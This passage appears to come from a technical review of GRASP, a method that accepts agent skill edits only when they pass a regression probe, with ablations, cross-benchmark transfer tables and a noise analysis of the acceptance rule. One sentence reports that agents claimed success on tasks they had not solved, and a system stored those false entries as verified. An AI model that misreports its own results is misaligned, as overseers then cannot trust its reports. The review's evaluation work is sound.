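Unchecked skills also cause losses in ordinary tool calling, though smaller ones. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* tested model-written skills on held-out multi-turn BFCL tasks. In five of the 30 combinations of skill-writing model and agent, the average over three runs was below the no-skill score, by at most 4.3 points. Across the study's five kinds of task, a quarter of the combinations scored lower with skills than without.

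GRASP did less well on MedAgentBench-v2, which has harder tasks. It raised gpt-oss-120b from 61.1% to 76.9%, but GPT-4.1 stayed at about 70%. On task types absent from training, three of the five models scored lower with GRASP than without skills, and DeepSeek fell from 83.6% to 67.0 ± 22.5%. The probe contains only tasks from the development set, so it can't detect harm to other task types.

The acceptance rule also does nothing to discourage edits that add needless calls to tasks that still pass. In MedAgentBench-v2, which allows eight actions per task, GPT-5.4 ran out of actions on an average of 6.7 of 64 tasks without skills and 8.7 with GRASP's library. With so few runs, the increase could be due to chance.

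### Removing parts of the test

Moll and colleagues removed parts of the procedure one at a time to find out which ones matter for gpt-oss-120b on MedAgentBench. They did three training runs with each reduced version.

| Version | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full GRASP | 88.8 ± 5.8 |
| No regression limit | 81.8 ± 1.8 |
| Probe contains only previously failed tasks | 80.2 ± 13.7 |
| Run the probe, but let the model choose the edit without its scores | 70.8 ± 14.0 |
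| Run the probe, but choose the edit at random | 67.2 ± 10.2 |
| No test, up to four edits per batch | 63.5 ± 3.9 |
| No test, one edit per batch | 40.1 ± 11.3 |

The two versions that ran the probe but ignored its scores are the best control. They used as much computing as full GRASP but scored 18 to 22 points lower, so most of the benefit comes from acting on those scores.

The evidence for the regression limit is weaker. Removing it lowered the score by 7.0 points, about two and a half standard errors, with only three runs. Testing on failures alone lowered the score by 8.6 points on average, but those runs varied so much that the difference could be chance. The second comparison should matter most for harm, because a probe without previously passed tasks can't detect that an edit has broken one.

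The abstract also states that writing skills without validation is no better than using no skills, which is true with one edit per batch but not with up to four. With up to four, the unvalidated edits raised accuracy from 40.6% to 63.5%, so many of them must have been useful.

Moll and colleagues also ran the rival methods with the same gate, and the number of model calls depended on how often each method changed its notes. A batch took 534 calls with GRASP and about 12,300 with sequential memory, which needs a test after every failure. With ExpeL, the gate had little to choose from because ExpeL's drafts often led to the same library. Testing one library takes about 88 calls (36 tasks at 2.44 calls each), so ExpeL's 114 probe calls per batch cover the current library and, on average, only 0.3 new ones, compared with 3.7 for GRASP. The gate can reject a bad edit from such a method, but it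 can choose only among the edits the method proposes.

### Frozen libraries in other models and interfaces

A library that passed the test with one model also helped other models on the same benchmark. Moll and colleagues froze the libraries of gpt-oss-120b, Gemini and GPT-5.4 and gave each to the other two models. All six combinations beat the receiving model's no-skill score. Gemini scored higher with gpt-oss-120b's library (79.7%) than with its own (71.4%), but gpt-oss-120b scored lower with GPT-5.4's library (76.0%) than with its own (88.8%).

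Moving a library to another benchmark was riskier. The table shows gpt-oss-120b's test accuracy, with five runs per cell. DBBench, a set of database queries, is a non-medical control.

| Library learned on | MedAgentBench | MedAgentBench-v2 | FHIR-AgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 40.6 ± 3.9 | 61.1 ± 4.6 | 51.5 ± 2.2 |
| MedAgentBench | 88.8 ± 5.8 | 78.1 ± 7.8 | 47.2 ± 6.7 |
| MedAgentBench-v2 | 51.6 ± 6.8 | 76.9 ± 4.0 | 45.7 ± 9.4 |
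| FHIR-AgentBench | 45.3 ± 4.4 | 67.2 ± 8.8 | 58.2 ± 3.4 |
| DBBench | 38.5 ± 2.4 | 57.8 ± 7.2 | 48.3 ± 3.1 |

The two versions of MedAgentBench share a tool-calling convention, and skills from each version helped on the other. FHIR-AgentBench also concerns medical records, but its agent calls Python tools and answers in free text. Every skill library from another benchmark lowered that agent's score. Moll and colleagues attribute the drop to "malformed calls" from skills written for the other convention.

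The mechanism is plausible because the patient-lookup skill contains lines such as `GET /fhir/Patient?identifier=S0789363`, which would fail if an agent copied them into a harness for Python tools. But Moll and colleagues don't show or count the malformed calls, and two results in the table don't fit the explanation well. First, the database library lowered the FHIR-AgentBench score by 3.2 points, almost as much as the MedAgentBench library's 4.3, and it lowered the other two scores by similar amounts. Some of the loss may therefore come from irrelevant text of any kind. Second, skills from FHIR-AgentBench, which were written for Python tools, didn't lower either score when agents had to write HTTP requests instead.

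The API-Bank experiment gave much stronger evidence that a foreign call format lowers scores, because converting the calls restored them. Converting the calls in these runs would show how many of the failed ones were correct apart from their format. In any case, a developer who moves a skill library to a new harness should repeat the regression test there, since passing in the old harness doesn't guarantee passing in the new one.

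### How often chance decides

GRASP runs each library on the probe only once. Even at a temperature of zero, which the agents used, outcomes vary between runs. Suppose each of the 18 previously passed tasks fails 10% of the time by chance, whatever the library. The current library and a harmless edit then each produce 1.8 failures on average. The two counts tie 22.7% of the time, and otherwise either is equally likely to be higher. The harmless edit meets the regression limit in all the ties and half of the other cases:

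0.227 + 0.773 / 2 ≈ 0.61

So the limit rejects 39% of harmless edits. Its decision depends heavily on how many failures the current library happens to have in its run. If there are none, a harmless edit passes only 15% of the time, but if there are four, it passes 97% of the time.

The limit also lets some harmful edits through. The table shows how often an edit passes if it makes a given number of the 18 tasks fail every time, first with one run per library and then with the total over three runs.

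| Tasks the edit really breaks | Meets the limit, one run | Meets the limit, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 56% |
| 1 | 41% | 24% |
| 3 | 10% | under 1% |

Repeated runs catch harmful edits much more reliably, but they also lower the pass rate of harmless edits toward 50%, because ties become rarer. To accept more harmless edits, the rule would need to tolerate small differences.

A useless edit can also pass both conditions. If each previously failed task has a 10% chance of passing by luck, an edit with no effect has a 37% chance of acceptance. In a batch of four such edits, the chance that at least one passes is about 67%. Most useless edits that pass would score between 1 and 3.

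Moll and colleagues argue that their gate accepts edits on margins well above this level, because the median margin was three tasks and the mean was four, with some as high as 15. A margin of three could still be chance if the outcomes were as noisy as in this example, though a margin of 15 certainly is not. They also found that a probe of 72 tasks did no better than one of 36, but the three runs with 72 tasks varied by 10.6 points, too much to rule out a moderate benefit. The strongest evidence that the scores are informative is still the drop of about 20 points when GRASP ignored them.

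Their records also suggest that written skills often do harm. A harmless edit should meet the regression limit at least half the time, however noisy the tasks are, because it is as likely to produce fewer failures than the current library as it is to produce more. Only 1.3 of every four proposed edits met it, so many of them must have broken tasks that the agent could already do.

Running the whole probe three times would increase the number of model calls per batch from 534 to about 1,360. Rerunning only the current library and the winning edit, twice more each, would bring the total to about 890. A simple memory method uses 145 calls per batch. These calls are needed only during training, though, and GRASP's finished library adds about 5,600 tokens to the prompt, compared with 34,500 for sequential memory.

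### Other rules for accepting a skill

Other 2026 methods also use held-out tasks to accept or reject skills, but they handle noise differently. *SAGE* (2026) adds a statistical test and keeps an edit only if its gains outweigh its regressions by more than chance would plausibly explain and the regressions stay under a limit. If gains and regressions were equally likely, the chance of three gains and no regressions in three changed tasks would be 1 in 8, so an ordinary test at the 0.05 level would reject an edit with GRASP's median margin. Five gains and no regressions would pass, at 1 in 32. Such a rule admits fewer useless skills but also rejects more that would have helped a little.

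*SkillSpec* (2026) averages three validation runs in one phase. In the other, it tests each new version once and compares the result with the stored score of the current version. *WikiSkill* (2026) also compares new versions with a stored best score. A stored score can be high by chance and then block later versions that are better. GRASP avoids this by rerunning the current library for every decision.

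*Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026), which concerns scripts for chip-design software, measures accuracy by averaging five runs on 20 validation tasks. Accuracy reached 88.0% after the second round of learning and fell to 80.0% after the third, so the gate discarded the third round's 52 new entries. Any acceptance rule also needs a grader that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports of success. In a separate test, the system accepted those reports instead of checking them against known answers, and it stored at least one false entry as verified on 12 of 24 tasks.

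The choice of tasks matters as much as the rule. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova et al., 2026) generates tasks from each skill's content and runs agents on them with and without the skill. This tests whether agents follow the skill and benefit from it where it applies, but not whether it disrupts unrelated tasks. To detect that disruption, GRASP's probe includes tasks the agent has already passed.

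### Keeping the final test separate

Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, describe a simpler gate called RSEA. After each round of learning, RSEA scores the rewritten advice on a validation set and saves the advice only if its score beats the best so far. If no version does better than the plain agent, the agent runs without any added text. This happened on WebShop, where every version lowered the validation score. On the same benchmark, Dynamic Cheatsheet, which has no gate, cut the average score from 0.429 to 0.136.

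The rule uses only the total score and sets no limit on regressions. Nguyen and colleagues call it "monotone-safe", but the guarantee covers only the validation tasks. On τ-bench, RSEA's validation score rose from 0.20 to 0.36, but the agent then passed 24 of the 60 test tasks, compared with 25 for the plain agent. Part of the apparent gain was probably luck, as with the gates that Zhang and Long tested.

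On this benchmark, the gate raised RSEA's test score by only 0.6 points, from 66.7% to 67.3%. Without the gate, RSEA chose its advice on the same tasks it had learned from, and it scored 100% on those tasks. Nguyen and colleagues describe the 33-point gap between that score and the test score as severe overfitting. The 100% was a badly inflated estimate, but the advice chosen without the gate was about as good as the advice chosen with it.

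Moll and colleagues use separate sets of tasks for development, validation and testing. GRASP learns and runs its probe on the development set, chooses the best version on the validation set, and runs that version once on the test set. The test run is necessary because a validation gain may not carry over to other tasks. On MedAgentBench-v2, the rival method SkillX raised GPT-5.4's best validation score by 5.3 points over no skills but lowered its test score by 2.1 points.

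GRASP's "held-out" probe is only partly independent of the edits it tests. Its tasks never come from the batch that prompted the edit, but the agent goes through the development set five times, so from the second pass on, the skill writer may already have seen a probe task fail, along with the expected answer. Moll and colleagues searched all 106 learned libraries for such answers and found 30 values copied from particular development tasks, all inside examples. They found no answers from the validation or test tasks in any skill's instructions. Details picked up from the development tasks could still give a skill an advantage on the probe, but not on the test set.
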